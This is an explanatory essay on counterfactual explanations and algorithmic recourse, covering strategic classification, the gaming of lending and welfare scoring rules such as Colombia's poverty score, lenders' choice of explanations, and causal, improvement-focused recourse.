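# Counterfactual explanations and recourse as tools for gaming algorithmic decisions

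## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how can it be used to game a decision?

Lenders, employers, universities and welfare agencies increasingly rely on statistical models to decide who gets a loan, a job, a place or a benefit. These models use a person's *features*, which are recorded facts such as income, debt or payment history. A *decision rule*, or policy, turns those features into a yes or a no. A *counterfactual explanation* states how a person's features would have to differ for the decision to be favourable. It gives the person something to act on without describing the model's inner workings, which may involve millions of variables. The person may then become better qualified, or may find a way to appear better qualified under the rule without being so.

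### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Suppose a lender turns down a woman who has five credit cards, $3,250 of debt, and no savings or retirement account. A counterfactual explanation would tell her that with $1,000 of debt, and everything else the same, she would have got the loan. The figures come from a hypothetical case in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018), where the borrower could also reverse the refusal by cutting her cards from five to three, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

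Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining automated decisions in this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They borrowed from philosophers' work on knowledge, in which a counterfactual describes a nearby possible world. In their definition, an explanation states that a person received score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and that the score would have been *p′* if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed constant. Ideally the explanation changes the values as little as possible, though they allow that several different explanations may help a person more than the single closest one.

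A counterfactual explanation doesn't have to describe a change the person can make. In one demonstration, a model scored law students using their grades, admissions test results and race. The explanation for one black student was that a test result of 33.5, together with being white, would have produced an average score. This is useful because it shows that the model depends on race, but the student can hardly follow it as advice.

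Ustun and colleagues added the condition that a recommended change be feasible for the person. A feasible change that would turn a refusal into an approval is called *recourse*. For a person with features *x*, they search for the easiest action *a* such that *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1, where *f* is the decision rule and +1 means approval. The action must come from a set of changes open to that person. For example, people cannot change their age, they can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and their number of credit cards must be a whole number. If no action in the set leads to approval, the person has no recourse under the rule.

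This happens with ordinary models. In an experiment on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. A lender could restore recourse by asking about recent defaults instead. But they acknowledge that a feature nobody can change is also one nobody can manipulate.

### Why decision-makers explain themselves

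Wachter and colleagues write that an explanation can help the person who receives it understand the decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result. Decision-makers also have reasons to give counterfactual explanations, because these disclose much less than the model's formula would, and because a lender gains a sound customer if the advice makes a likely defaulter better able to repay.

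The law is another reason. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union found that a customer was entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision about her came about. An Austrian telephone operator had refused her a contract after an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*. The contract was for ten euros, and the data the company disclosed to her showed very good creditworthiness, according to heise online's news report *ECJ*. The judgment superseded the 2017 view of Wachter and colleagues that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation.

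The judgment is more cautious about counterfactuals than some summaries suggest. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. To do this, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her only the algorithm is not enough. A counterfactual explanation is therefore one suitable way to meet the duty, but the court did not make it compulsory.

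American lenders have had a similar duty for much longer. As Ustun and colleagues described it in 2019, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act required lenders to send anyone they refused an *adverse action notice* with the principal reason. They observed that such a notice may contain nothing the applicant can act on. A notice that gives "too much debt" as the reason, for example, leaves out how much less debt would have been enough. They proposed adding a list of sufficient changes like the one above.

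### Strategic classification and Goodhart's law

*Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules applied to people who change their features in response to the rule. Much of the later work starts from the model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The model is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a move and the other then chooses its best response. The decision-maker publishes a rule. Each person sees it and may change their features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Approval is worth +1 to them and refusal −1, so going from refusal to approval gains them 2. A person whom the rule would refuse finds the lowest-cost change that would get them approved, and makes it only if it costs less than 2.

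Their example is school admissions. The number of books in a child's home correlates with success at school, so a school might be tempted to use it to choose students. But books are cheap, and parents can fill an attic with ones nobody reads.

In an invented example, only children from homes with at least 100 books will do well, and each extra book costs a family 0.05 on the scale above. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, a family with 61 books buys 39 more at a cost of 1.95, and its child gets in. If the school publishes a cutoff of 139, that family gives up, and so does a family with 99 books, which would need 40 more at a cost of exactly 2. A family with 100 books needs only 39 more, so it still buys them. The school now admits exactly the children it wanted, but some of their parents had to buy books that don't make the children do any better.

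Hardt and colleagues proved that for a broad class of costs, which includes this one, a decision-maker can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule of this defensive sort from data. The problem is computationally intractable for costs in general. Their model also assumes that a person's true qualification depends only on their original features, so no change a person makes can improve it. This assumption matters a good deal for explanations.

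The model also assumes that people calculate correctly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often do not. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge results against a personal reference point and misjudge small probabilities, so some give up on a change that would have benefited them and others change more than they need to. Both errors hurt a decision-maker who expected everyone to calculate correctly. In the school example, a family with 110 books that does not bother to buy more would lose a place its child deserved.

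The number of books is a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for the quality the decision-maker cares about. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for it. Proxies are vulnerable to this because they are usually linked to the quality only indirectly. Homes full of books tend to be homes where people read, but if the books alone are rewarded, homes with many books and no readers start to appear in the data. How much value a proxy loses depends on how easily people can change it without changing the quality it stands for. Ustun and colleagues contrast income, which bears directly on whether someone can repay a loan, with "ancillary" features such as social media presence, which are prone to manipulation.

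The parents in this game have seen the whole rule, but a refused borrower with one counterfactual explanation knows much less. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, adapt the game to her situation. Their decision-maker knows that people will act on the explanations it gives, and chooses them to maximise *utility*, which is the average gain from approvals when each good outcome counts as a benefit and each approval has a fixed cost.

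### What people can do with an explanation

The borrower with $3,250 of debt may respond by paying it down out of her earnings. If this makes her more likely to repay the new loan, it is an *improvement*, a change that raises her true chance of the outcome the rule is meant to predict. Or she may turn to *gaming*, changing the rule's input features to get a better decision without becoming better qualified.

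The refusal may also have been a mistake. The lender's file might show that she owes $3,250 when she owes $325. Wachter and colleagues regard finding such errors as an important use of counterfactual explanations, since they direct a person to the entries worth checking. Or the file may be accurate but the rule wrong about her, because she would have repaid the loan without changing anything. If she then opens two accounts she doesn't need, just to get past the rule, she is no better qualified than before, and her conduct looks just like gaming from the outside. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) count strategic behaviour as gaming only if it wins an unwarranted approval, which excludes both improving one's eligibility and escaping an unjustified refusal. That distinction seems right. The family with 100 books that buys 39 more is correcting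 for the school's defences, and the school loses nothing by admitting the child.

Gaming proper can take several routes. One is to make a real change that has no bearing on qualification. Ustun and colleagues trained a model to predict financial distress from a dataset of 150,000 borrowers and listed the changes that would reverse its refusal of a typical 28-year-old. The list included going from 11 open loans and credit lines to 12, and raising the share of available credit in use from 35.89% to 36.63%. Both changes are honest and easy to verify, and it is hard to see how either would keep anyone out of financial distress. (Which changes do improve a person is a causal question, and a model built only to predict cannot settle it.)

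A person can also game a decision by *misreporting*, which means giving false information about their features. Lv and colleagues mention loan applicants who temporarily inflate their reported income. A counterfactual explanation helps such applicants by showing how much income they need to report to be approved. Lenders can protect themselves by verifying what applicants report, but some features are easier to verify than others. A credit bureau may have a record of a debt, for example, while informal income leaves little trace.

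The remaining route is to reconstruct the rule from explanations given to more than one person. Each explanation reveals a set of features that the rule would approve, and if it describes the smallest sufficient change, that point lies at the boundary between yes and no. If the boundary is a straight line in two features, two different boundary points are enough to recover it. Rules with more features require more points, but people can pool them. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez note that an adversary could reconstruct an entire rule by impersonating people with different features, and they cap the number of distinct explanations partly for that reason. Ustun and colleagues cite a real crowdsourced attempt to reverse-engineer the German credit score Schufa. Reconstructing a rule gives everyone, including people who have never applied, the knowledge that the other two routes require, though it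 does not by itself game a decision.

### The Colombian poverty score

Colombia is a well-documented case of what can happen when a scoring formula becomes known. In the 1990s the government began scoring households from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on door-to-door interviews about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances. Municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers. Urban families scoring 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. Sometime after July 1997, the central government gave municipal administrators the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp break in the distribution of scores appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold at the time of that release.

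The detailed figures come from the March 2010 draft of the article, Camacho and Conover (2010), which covers about 18 million people in urban areas. The estimated break at a score of 47 was close to zero in 1997 (0.024), then rose to 0.868 in 1998 and 1.683 in 2001 as scores piled up just on the eligible side. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, scored with the same formula, showed no break, so a change in the number of poor people cannot explain it.

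Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, which suggests that the manipulation was usually in the answers. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and identical answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them fell below the threshold. The break was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits their view that local politicians were buying support. They estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of roughly 7% of the health and social security budget.

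This case involved disclosing a complete formula to officials, not giving explanations to applicants. The officials controlled the data that went into the formula, could alter thousands of records at a time and had votes to gain. A refused applicant with one recommended change has none of these advantages. The case is therefore strong evidence that misreporting can follow disclosure when the people who learn the rule also control its inputs, but much weaker evidence about counterfactual explanations. Secrecy did not end the problem either. The government withheld the formula for its second census, begun in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite later research documenting that individuals manipulated that census.

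## Which explanations should a decision-maker give if people will act on them?

A lender that gives counterfactual explanations can choose how many different explanations to give and who receives each one, whereas the Colombian government could only release its whole formula or withhold it. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez work out which choice earns the lender the most. Under their assumptions, well-chosen explanations raise the lender's utility, but the most profitable plan can involve refusing people it would otherwise approve.

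### How the model works

The model groups people by *feature value*, a complete combination of features, such as a particular band of income together with a particular band of debt. The decision rule cannot distinguish between people with the same feature value. For each feature value *x*, the lender knows what share of the population has it, *P*(*x*), and the chance that someone who has it will repay, *P*(*y* = 1 | *x*). Each approval costs the lender a fixed amount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, expressed as a fraction of the value of a repaid loan. A lender with γ = 0.85 expects to profit from an applicant only if the chance of repayment is above 85%. If nobody changed their features, its best rule would be to approve everyone above that cutoff.

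The lender first commits to a rule π and to a set *A* of at most *k* feature values, all of which the rule is certain to approve. It then privately gives each refused person one of these values as her explanation. She learns that reaching it guarantees approval, but not what the rule is or what the lender told anyone else. Changing her features takes effort *c*, on a scale where going from certain refusal to certain approval is worth 1. She follows the advice if *c* is at most 1, and otherwise keeps her current features. If several values in *A* are within her reach, the lender tells her the one with the highest chance of repayment, even when another would take less effort.

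The lender's utility is

*u*(π, *A*) = Σ *P*(*x* | π, *A*) × π(*x*) × [*P*(*y* = 1 | *x*) − γ]

where the sum runs over all feature values. *P*(*x* | π, *A*) is the share of people at *x* after everyone has responded, and π(*x*) is the probability that the rule approves them there. Explanations raise utility by moving people to feature values with a better chance of repayment.

Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, assume people respond in the same way. They defend this as a minimal kind of rationality, since someone who doesn't know the rule has little reason to try costly changes of her own. They also show that following such advice never leaves a person worse off than staying put, because she knows what she will get and can compare it with the cost. Vaguer explanations don't guarantee this. In a simulation of 100 people, two methods that describe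 roughly how the model behaves near a person's current position led 49% and 95% of them to make changes whose cost exceeded the benefit.

The cap *k* protects the lender's trade secret by making the rule harder to reconstruct. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez take the concern about trade secrets from Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. The obvious ways to make explanations more helpful are to offer several alternatives or a tool for trying out changes, but Barocas and colleagues warn that both eventually risk revealing the model. The theory doesn't determine how large *k* can safely be, so the lender has to choose it.

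### An example with three feature values

In a small example from the appendix of Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, where γ is 0.1, the choice of explanations and the choice of rule interact.

| Feature value | Share of people | Chance of a good outcome | Cost of moving to value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Everyone in this population is worth approving. A lender that approves them all and explains nothing gets a utility of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.44. If it instead approves only people at value 1 and gives value 1 as the explanation to everyone else, its utility rises to 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, because moving to value 1 costs less than 1 from either of the other values and so everyone ends up there.

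Adding another explanation makes the lender worse off. If the lender adds value 2 to the set, it must also approve the people already at value 2, because an explanation is a promise of approval. Those people then have no reason to move. Only the people at value 3 still move to value 1, and the lender's utility falls to 0.5.

So the lender reaches 0.9 by refusing nine people in ten, all of whom it could have approved at a profit. Each of them then incurs a cost of 0.3 or 0.4 to get an approval they could otherwise have had at no cost. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that, for any given set of explanations, the best rule refuses a profitable applicant whenever she can reach, at a cost of at most 1, an explained value with a better chance of a good outcome, unless her own feature value is in the set. The guarantee that advice never harms people still holds here, but only in comparison with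 staying refused, not with the approval that a simple cutoff would have given them.

*Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2023, revised 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. The lender sees a noisy score and can accept an applicant, reject them, or set a requirement such as paying off debt. Completing the requirement makes any applicant more valuable to the lender, and unprofitable applicants tend to find it harder. In the paper's worked example, a lender that can only accept or reject accepts anyone with at least a 60% chance of being profitable. If it can also set requirements, it does so for everyone between 36.2% and 66.1%. Applicants between 36.2% and 60% gain a route to approval, while those between 60% and 66.1% must meet a requirement for approval they would otherwise have received without one.

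Their real-world case is Path to Apple Card, which gives some people rejected for Apple's credit card personalised steps to follow, such as reducing debt or making payments on time. Apple reported in January 2024 that more than 200,000 people had obtained the card after completing the programme. Apple doesn't invite every rejected applicant, which fits the prediction that lenders will offer recourse selectively. But the 200,000 figure can't show whether Apple would have approved any of these people outright if the programme had not existed.

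### Finding good explanations

A lender can check every option by hand when there are three feature values, but there are more than 10³³ ways to choose 20 from 400. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, whether the rule is fixed in advance or the lender chooses it along with the explanations. This means no algorithm can solve every case in reasonable (polynomial) time unless P = NP.

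The proof uses *set cover*, the problem of deciding whether *k* sets from a collection are enough to include every item on a list. In the lending version, each item becomes a group of refused people whose chance of repaying is exactly γ, so approving them as they are would add nothing to the lender's utility. Each set becomes an approved feature value that nobody has yet, where the chance of repaying is 1. The cost of moving there is 0 if the set contains the item and 2 if it doesn't. The lender then gets the maximum utility, 1 − γ, only if its *k* explanations give every group a value it can move to at no cost, which is the same as *k* sets covering every item. A fast method for choosing the best explanations would therefore also solve set cover quickly, and set cover is known to be NP-hard.

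Good approximations are possible because explanations have diminishing returns. Take a refused group that makes up 20% of the population, with γ = 0.6. An explanation that takes this group to a repayment chance of 0.8 adds 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.04 to utility if the group had no other advice worth following. If an earlier explanation already takes them to 0.7, the new one adds only 0.02. In symbols, let *f*(*A*) be the utility of a set of explanations under a fixed rule. Then whenever *B* contains everything in *A*, and *x* is not yet in *B*,

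*f*(*A* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*B*).

A function with this property is *submodular*. Under a fixed rule, *f* is also *monotone*, meaning that an extra explanation never lowers utility. This holds because the lender gives the explanation only to people for whom it improves on what they would otherwise do.

Because of these two properties, a simple greedy algorithm always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible utility. The algorithm starts with no explanations and keeps adding whichever one raises utility most, until it has *k*. *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1 − 1/*e* as the optimal ratio for monotone problems.

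Choosing the rule and the explanations together is harder. The lender still has to search only over sets of explanations, because the result above gives the best rule for each set. But utility is no longer monotone, as the fall from 0.9 to 0.5 showed, so the greedy algorithm does not guarantee any constant fraction of the best possible utility (*Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization*, 2022). Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez therefore use a randomised version, which picks one of the top *k* candidates at random at each step. Averaged over its random choices, it guarantees at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the best possible utility (*Maximizing Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Functions with Cardinality Constraints*, 2016).

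Aggarwal and Du (2026), in *A (2√3 − 3)-Approximation for Online and Offline Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization*, have since raised the guarantee from 37% to about 46.4% of the best utility, close to the known ceiling of about 47.0% for efficient algorithms. These worst-case guarantees are still of little use to a lender. In the three-value example, they come to 0.33 and 0.42, both less than the 0.44 that the lender gets by approving everyone and explaining nothing. The method's practical value therefore depends on how well it performs on data.

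### Tests on loans and credit cards

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez used data on 1,266,817 loans made through the American lending platform LendingClub between 2007 and 2018, and on 30,000 credit card holders. They grouped similar people to get 400 feature values for the loans and 3,200 for the cards, and estimated the chance of repayment for each value. They set γ to 0.97 for the loans and 0.85 for the cards so that a simple cutoff would approve half the people. In the main comparison, the lender could use 20 explanations for the loans and 160 for the cards.

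The advice was tested only on simulated applicants, who followed it whenever the cost was at most 1. The cost was a constant, α, times the largest change in percentile rank that the advice required in any one feature. With α = 2, which several of the tests used, a borrower at the 20th percentile for income would be willing to climb to the 70th to get a loan, and equally large changes to her debt and length of employment would not raise the cost. This seems a generous assumption about how much people would change. The loan data also cover only applications that LendingClub had accepted, so LendingClub had accepted even the people whom the simulated lender refused.

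All three baselines in the comparison used the simple cutoff. One gave no explanations, another gave the explanations that were easiest for people to follow, and the third tried to give as many people as possible some advice worth following. The greedy algorithm kept the cutoff but chose explanations to maximise utility, and the joint algorithm chose the rule as well. Both algorithms consistently beat all the baselines. The joint algorithm's advantage grew as features became easier to change, and it was clearest for the credit cards, where people cannot erase a record of late payments. With the cutoff in place, most card holders did not improve their chance of repaying even when the greedy algorithm chose the advice, but a large share did once the rule could change too. Unlike the other methods, the joint algorithm can refuse people above the cutoff until they change their features.

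Vo and colleagues later extended the joint approach to features that vary continuously. On a German credit dataset, their version had an F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for methods that fixed the form of the explanations in advance. They too simulated how people would respond.

Because the model assumes that people keep their explanations to themselves, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez also tested what happens when they don't. Each person had some probability of seeing one additional explanation, picked at random from the set, and followed whichever benefited her most. The joint algorithm kept a significant advantage even when leaks were common. This is a fairly mild test, since nobody pooled enough explanations to reconstruct the rule and nobody lied about their features. Where people can misreport, a lender may do better by withholding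 recourse from some of them, as Chen, Estornell and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Give or Not to Give?*

Maximising utility also left some people out. When the lender had 32 explanations to give to card holders, the greedy algorithm favoured the large age groups between 25 and 59 and completely ignored the potential of people over 60 to improve. Nobody can change their age, so an explanation written for a 40-year-old is useless to a 65-year-old, and one that serves a small group adds little to total utility. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez therefore limited how many explanations could go to each age group (a *partition matroid* constraint), which made the improvement more even across ages. The constraint lowers the greedy algorithm's guarantee from 63% to 50%, and a lender that cares only about utility has no reason to adopt it.

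### Cheapest or most improving advice?

The lender in this model may give advice that is harder to follow than approval requires. One card holder in the data, an unmarried student under 25, had an estimated 16% risk of default, just above the 15% limit. To follow the easiest advice, she would cut her monthly bill by about $150 and limit high spending to two months in six, which would lower her estimated risk to 13%. Under the greedy algorithm's advice, she would cut the bill by about $400, limit high spending to one month in six, and raise her largest monthly payment from $191 to $221, for an estimated risk of 11%.

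Either plan would get her approved, but the harder one doubles the lender's expected gain from her, from 0.02 to 0.04 on the utility scale. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez answer the natural objection that this advice serves the bank by arguing that the harder plan improves her more, which is likely to leave her better off in the long run. They add that she would be willing to follow either plan, because approval is worth more to her than what either plan requires of her.

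The argument from willingness is weak, because a person may be willing to pay $90 for something and still prefer to pay $40. Someone who saw both plans would choose the easier one, at least under the model's assumption that people care only about getting approved and how much effort it takes. The model leaves out their long-run well-being. The simulation cited in support finds that people put more effort into changing under the paper's methods, but it doesn't measure whether they benefited.

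The argument about self-improvement is better, because the easiest route to approval may do a person no good. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, argue that recommending a change that wins acceptance without improving the person amounts to recommending that she fool the predictor. For the student, lower bills and fewer months of high spending do sound like better finances. But the bank decides how much improvement to ask for, and it profits from asking for more. Barocas and colleagues argue that partial explanations generally have this problem, because the power to choose what to disclose leads to paternalism at best and self-dealing at worst. Showing the student both plans, with the estimated risk under each, would let her decide whether the extra two percentage points are worth another $250 off her monthly bill. The bank would lose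 some utility whenever people took the easier plan, and it would reveal a little more of its rule.

The case for the harder plan, and all the gains in utility, depend on *P*(*y* = 1 | *x*) staying fixed after people change. This means that a person who moves to a new feature value must be exactly as likely to repay as the people who were already there. In the three-value example, the utility of 0.9 requires everyone who leaves value 2, where the chance of a good outcome is 50%, to have a 100% chance at value 1. The student's own advice gives some reason for doubt, since the profile with the 11% risk also has a lower most recent payment than hers, $100 instead of $123, and it is hard to see how paying less would make her a safer borrower. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez say they make the assumption for simplicity and that it is likely to fail in practice. They cite Goodhart's law, since the chance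 of repayment at a given feature value may shift once people aim for it, if something the lender doesn't observe also affects repayment. Advice that ignores causes can then encourage gaming and make the model less accurate, as Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*.

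## When does following the advice improve the person, and when only the score?

In the three-value example, the lender risked little by assuming that everyone who moved to value 1 would become certain to repay, because with γ = 0.1 everybody was worth approving anyway. Raising γ to 0.6 makes the assumption matter. (The calculation that follows uses the formula and population of Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez but does not appear in their paper.)

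With γ = 0.6, only people at value 1 are worth approving. A lender that approves them and advises nobody has a utility of 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.6) = 0.04. If it advises everyone else to move to value 1, and they all do, the formula gives a utility of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.40. But if the moves change only people's features and not their chance of repaying, the lender approves the whole population, of whom 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 54% repay, and its utility is 0.54 − 0.60 = −0.06.

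The advice may improve only some of the people who follow it. If a share *s* of the movers from each group become certain to repay and the others stay as they were, utility is −0.06 + 0.46*s*. This exceeds 0.04 once *s* is above about 22%. So the advice can benefit the lender even if it fails for most people, but the lender needs some idea of how often it works. The lender can't learn this from its past records, because they describe people who were already at value 1, not people who moved there on advice.

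### Causes, effects and shared causes

A feature can predict an outcome because it causes the outcome, because the outcome causes it, or because something else causes both. A model built only to predict will use any of these links, but a person improves only by changing a cause of the outcome.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. A master's degree in software engineering makes people better programmers, so it is a cause of skill. Activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, is an effect of skill in this example, because good programmers tend to contribute more. An applicant who installs a tool that submits trivial changes every day can make her profile look busier without becoming a better programmer.

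Shared causes are harder to spot. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of an insurer that predicts the risk of insuring a car. Defensive drivers tend to choose minivans and are less risky to insure, but the insurer can't observe how defensively someone drives, so its model treats a minivan as a sign of low risk. A driver might learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would get a better decision with a minivan, but buying one won't make her drive more defensively.

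A feature can also be a cause in one setting and an effect in another. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses the example of contributions to open-source software. Rewarding contributions improves people if contributing teaches them to program, but not if skilled people merely contribute more. Both explanations predict the same correlation between contributions and skill.

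Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule produces as the average outcome after people respond to it minus the average outcome before. They classify a rule as encouraging improvement if this difference is positive, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Because the measure is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if most people game it, as long as the rest improve enough.

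### Which rules reward improvement?

Miller and colleagues show that a decision-maker can prevent gaming without limiting the features to causes of the outcome. An exam score is an effect of knowledge, but rewarding it can still make students learn if studying is the easiest way to raise it. In their mathematical version, a rule uses only an effect of the outcome, yet people improve because changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. What a rule encourages therefore depends on how hard each option is for people, as well as on the causal links.

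They also prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. Suppose an analyst knows that two variables are directly linked but not which causes the other. She treats the second as the outcome, assumes that people can change the first effortlessly but would find anything else too hard to change, and asks for a rule that encourages improvement. If such a rule exists, the first variable causes the second; otherwise, the second causes the first. A method that could always find improving rules could therefore discover the whole causal structure by repeating this test for every link. Data from passive observation generally can't reveal that structure, although experiments can. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average, which holds in a broad class of causal models but not in all.

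Miller and colleagues describe this as a reason why incentive schemes fail when their designers leave out causes, not as proof that the task is hopeless. Someone who already knows which activities are worthwhile can make progress, and *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows how much.

In their model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the features this effort produces, such as test and homework scores. A student can raise both scores by studying, raise the test score by cheating, or raise the homework score by copying answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one score. If only the test counts, students do best by cheating. If both scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the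 average and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so students do best by studying.

No grading scheme could get students to study if cheating added 5 points an hour to one score and copying added 5 to the other. A student could split an hour between them and gain 2.5 points on both scores, which beats studying however the scores are weighted. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can induce a pattern of effort exactly when people can't swap it for another mix that gives them better features. If any rule that rewards better features can induce that pattern, so can a weighted sum of the features.

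An explanation that names one feature is like a course graded only on a test, because it encourages people to change that feature in the easiest way. Asking for several changes that would normally accompany real improvement could make gaming less attractive, but it could also make the advice harder to follow. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people understand the rule and how their effort affects it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to people who may not fully understand either, which is closer to a refused borrower's position.

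### Advice that aims at improvement

A decision-maker can also leave the rule alone and change the advice. This keeps useful predictors such as GitHub activity in the model but stops recommending that people manipulate them. The method that König and colleagues proposed in 2022, *improvement-focused causal recourse*, does this by looking for the cheapest action *a* that satisfies

*P*(*Y* = 1 after *a* | *x*) ≥ *p*

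where *x* is the person's current features, *Y* = 1 is the good outcome itself, and *p* is a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. An ordinary counterfactual explanation requires only that the rule say yes. If every action has some cost, the method never recommends changing something that isn't a cause of the outcome, because the effort would be wasted.

One version predicts the effect on the particular individual, which requires a full *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes. The other predicts the average effect among people who share the features that the action does not affect. It needs only the *causal graph*, a diagram of which variables affect which, but it also assumes that no hidden factor affects two of the variables, so it does not apply to cases like the minivan.

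A person who improves still needs the rule to recognise it. Suppose the rule approves anyone whose predicted chance is above *t*, and its predictions remain accurate on average after people act. People who follow the advice then have an average score of at least *p*. Those whom the rule still refuses score at most *t*, and those it approves score at most 1, so the share approved must be at least

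(*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

With *p* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.5, the guarantee of approval is 90%, but it weakens quickly as the cutoff rises. With the same *p*, it falls to 67% at the 85% cutoff that Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez used for credit cards, and there is no guarantee at their 97% cutoff for loans. The individual version also requires a special predictor that takes account of a person's features before the change.

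König and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose causal structure they knew. The skill test predicts programming skill from its causes (experience and education) and its effects (GitHub statistics). The Covid test predicts whether someone is free of the disease, using symptoms and causes such as vaccination. The table compares ordinary counterfactual explanations with the individual version of the new method at 95% confidence. "Approved after refit" means approval by similar models fitted again to the original data. "Cost" is in arbitrary units that differ between tests.

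| Test | Advice | Improved | Approved | Approved after refit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| Three causes | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Two causes, one effect | Counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| Two causes, one effect | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
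| Programming skill | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

In the skill test, people who followed the ordinary explanations only polished their GitHub profiles, and none became a better programmer. Getting a degree or more experience did improve their skills, but took about eight times as much effort. A method that accounts for how features affect one another also improved almost nobody in this test, because it still aims only at approval and ignores whether the person becomes more skilled.

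These conditions favour the new method because it had the correct causal model. Even so, the version that uses only the causal graph fell short of its targets in the Covid test, improving 90% of people when the target was 95% and 61% when the target was 75%.

### What happens when the lender retrains its model

Gaming changes the data that the next model learns from. In the calculation with γ = 0.6, if nobody actually improves, only 54% of the people now at value 1 repay. A lender that retrains on this data will stop approving people at value 1. Those who moved there lose the approval they worked for, and those who were there from the start lose theirs too, even though they were certain to repay.

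König, Fokkema and colleagues call advice *performatively valid* if people who follow it still get approved by the best model retrained on data that includes them. They prove that advice can be invalid if it tells people to change features that are effects of the outcome. It can also be invalid if the choice of advice depends on those features, because the advice people received may then reveal something about them that their new features don't. In their simulations, ordinary counterfactual explanations often became invalid, while improvement-focused advice stayed valid across a wide range of causal models.

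In a small example from the 2022 paper by König and colleagues, a hospital's model admits visitors without Covid symptoms, so those it turns away are advised to suppress theirs, for instance with cough drops. Among people who follow this advice, the model's accuracy falls from about 95% to about 5%. After retraining on a mixture of old and new data, the model turns away everyone who is unvaccinated, with or without symptoms.

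Real improvement may not be enough either if places are limited. König and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the threshold may rise when more people qualify.

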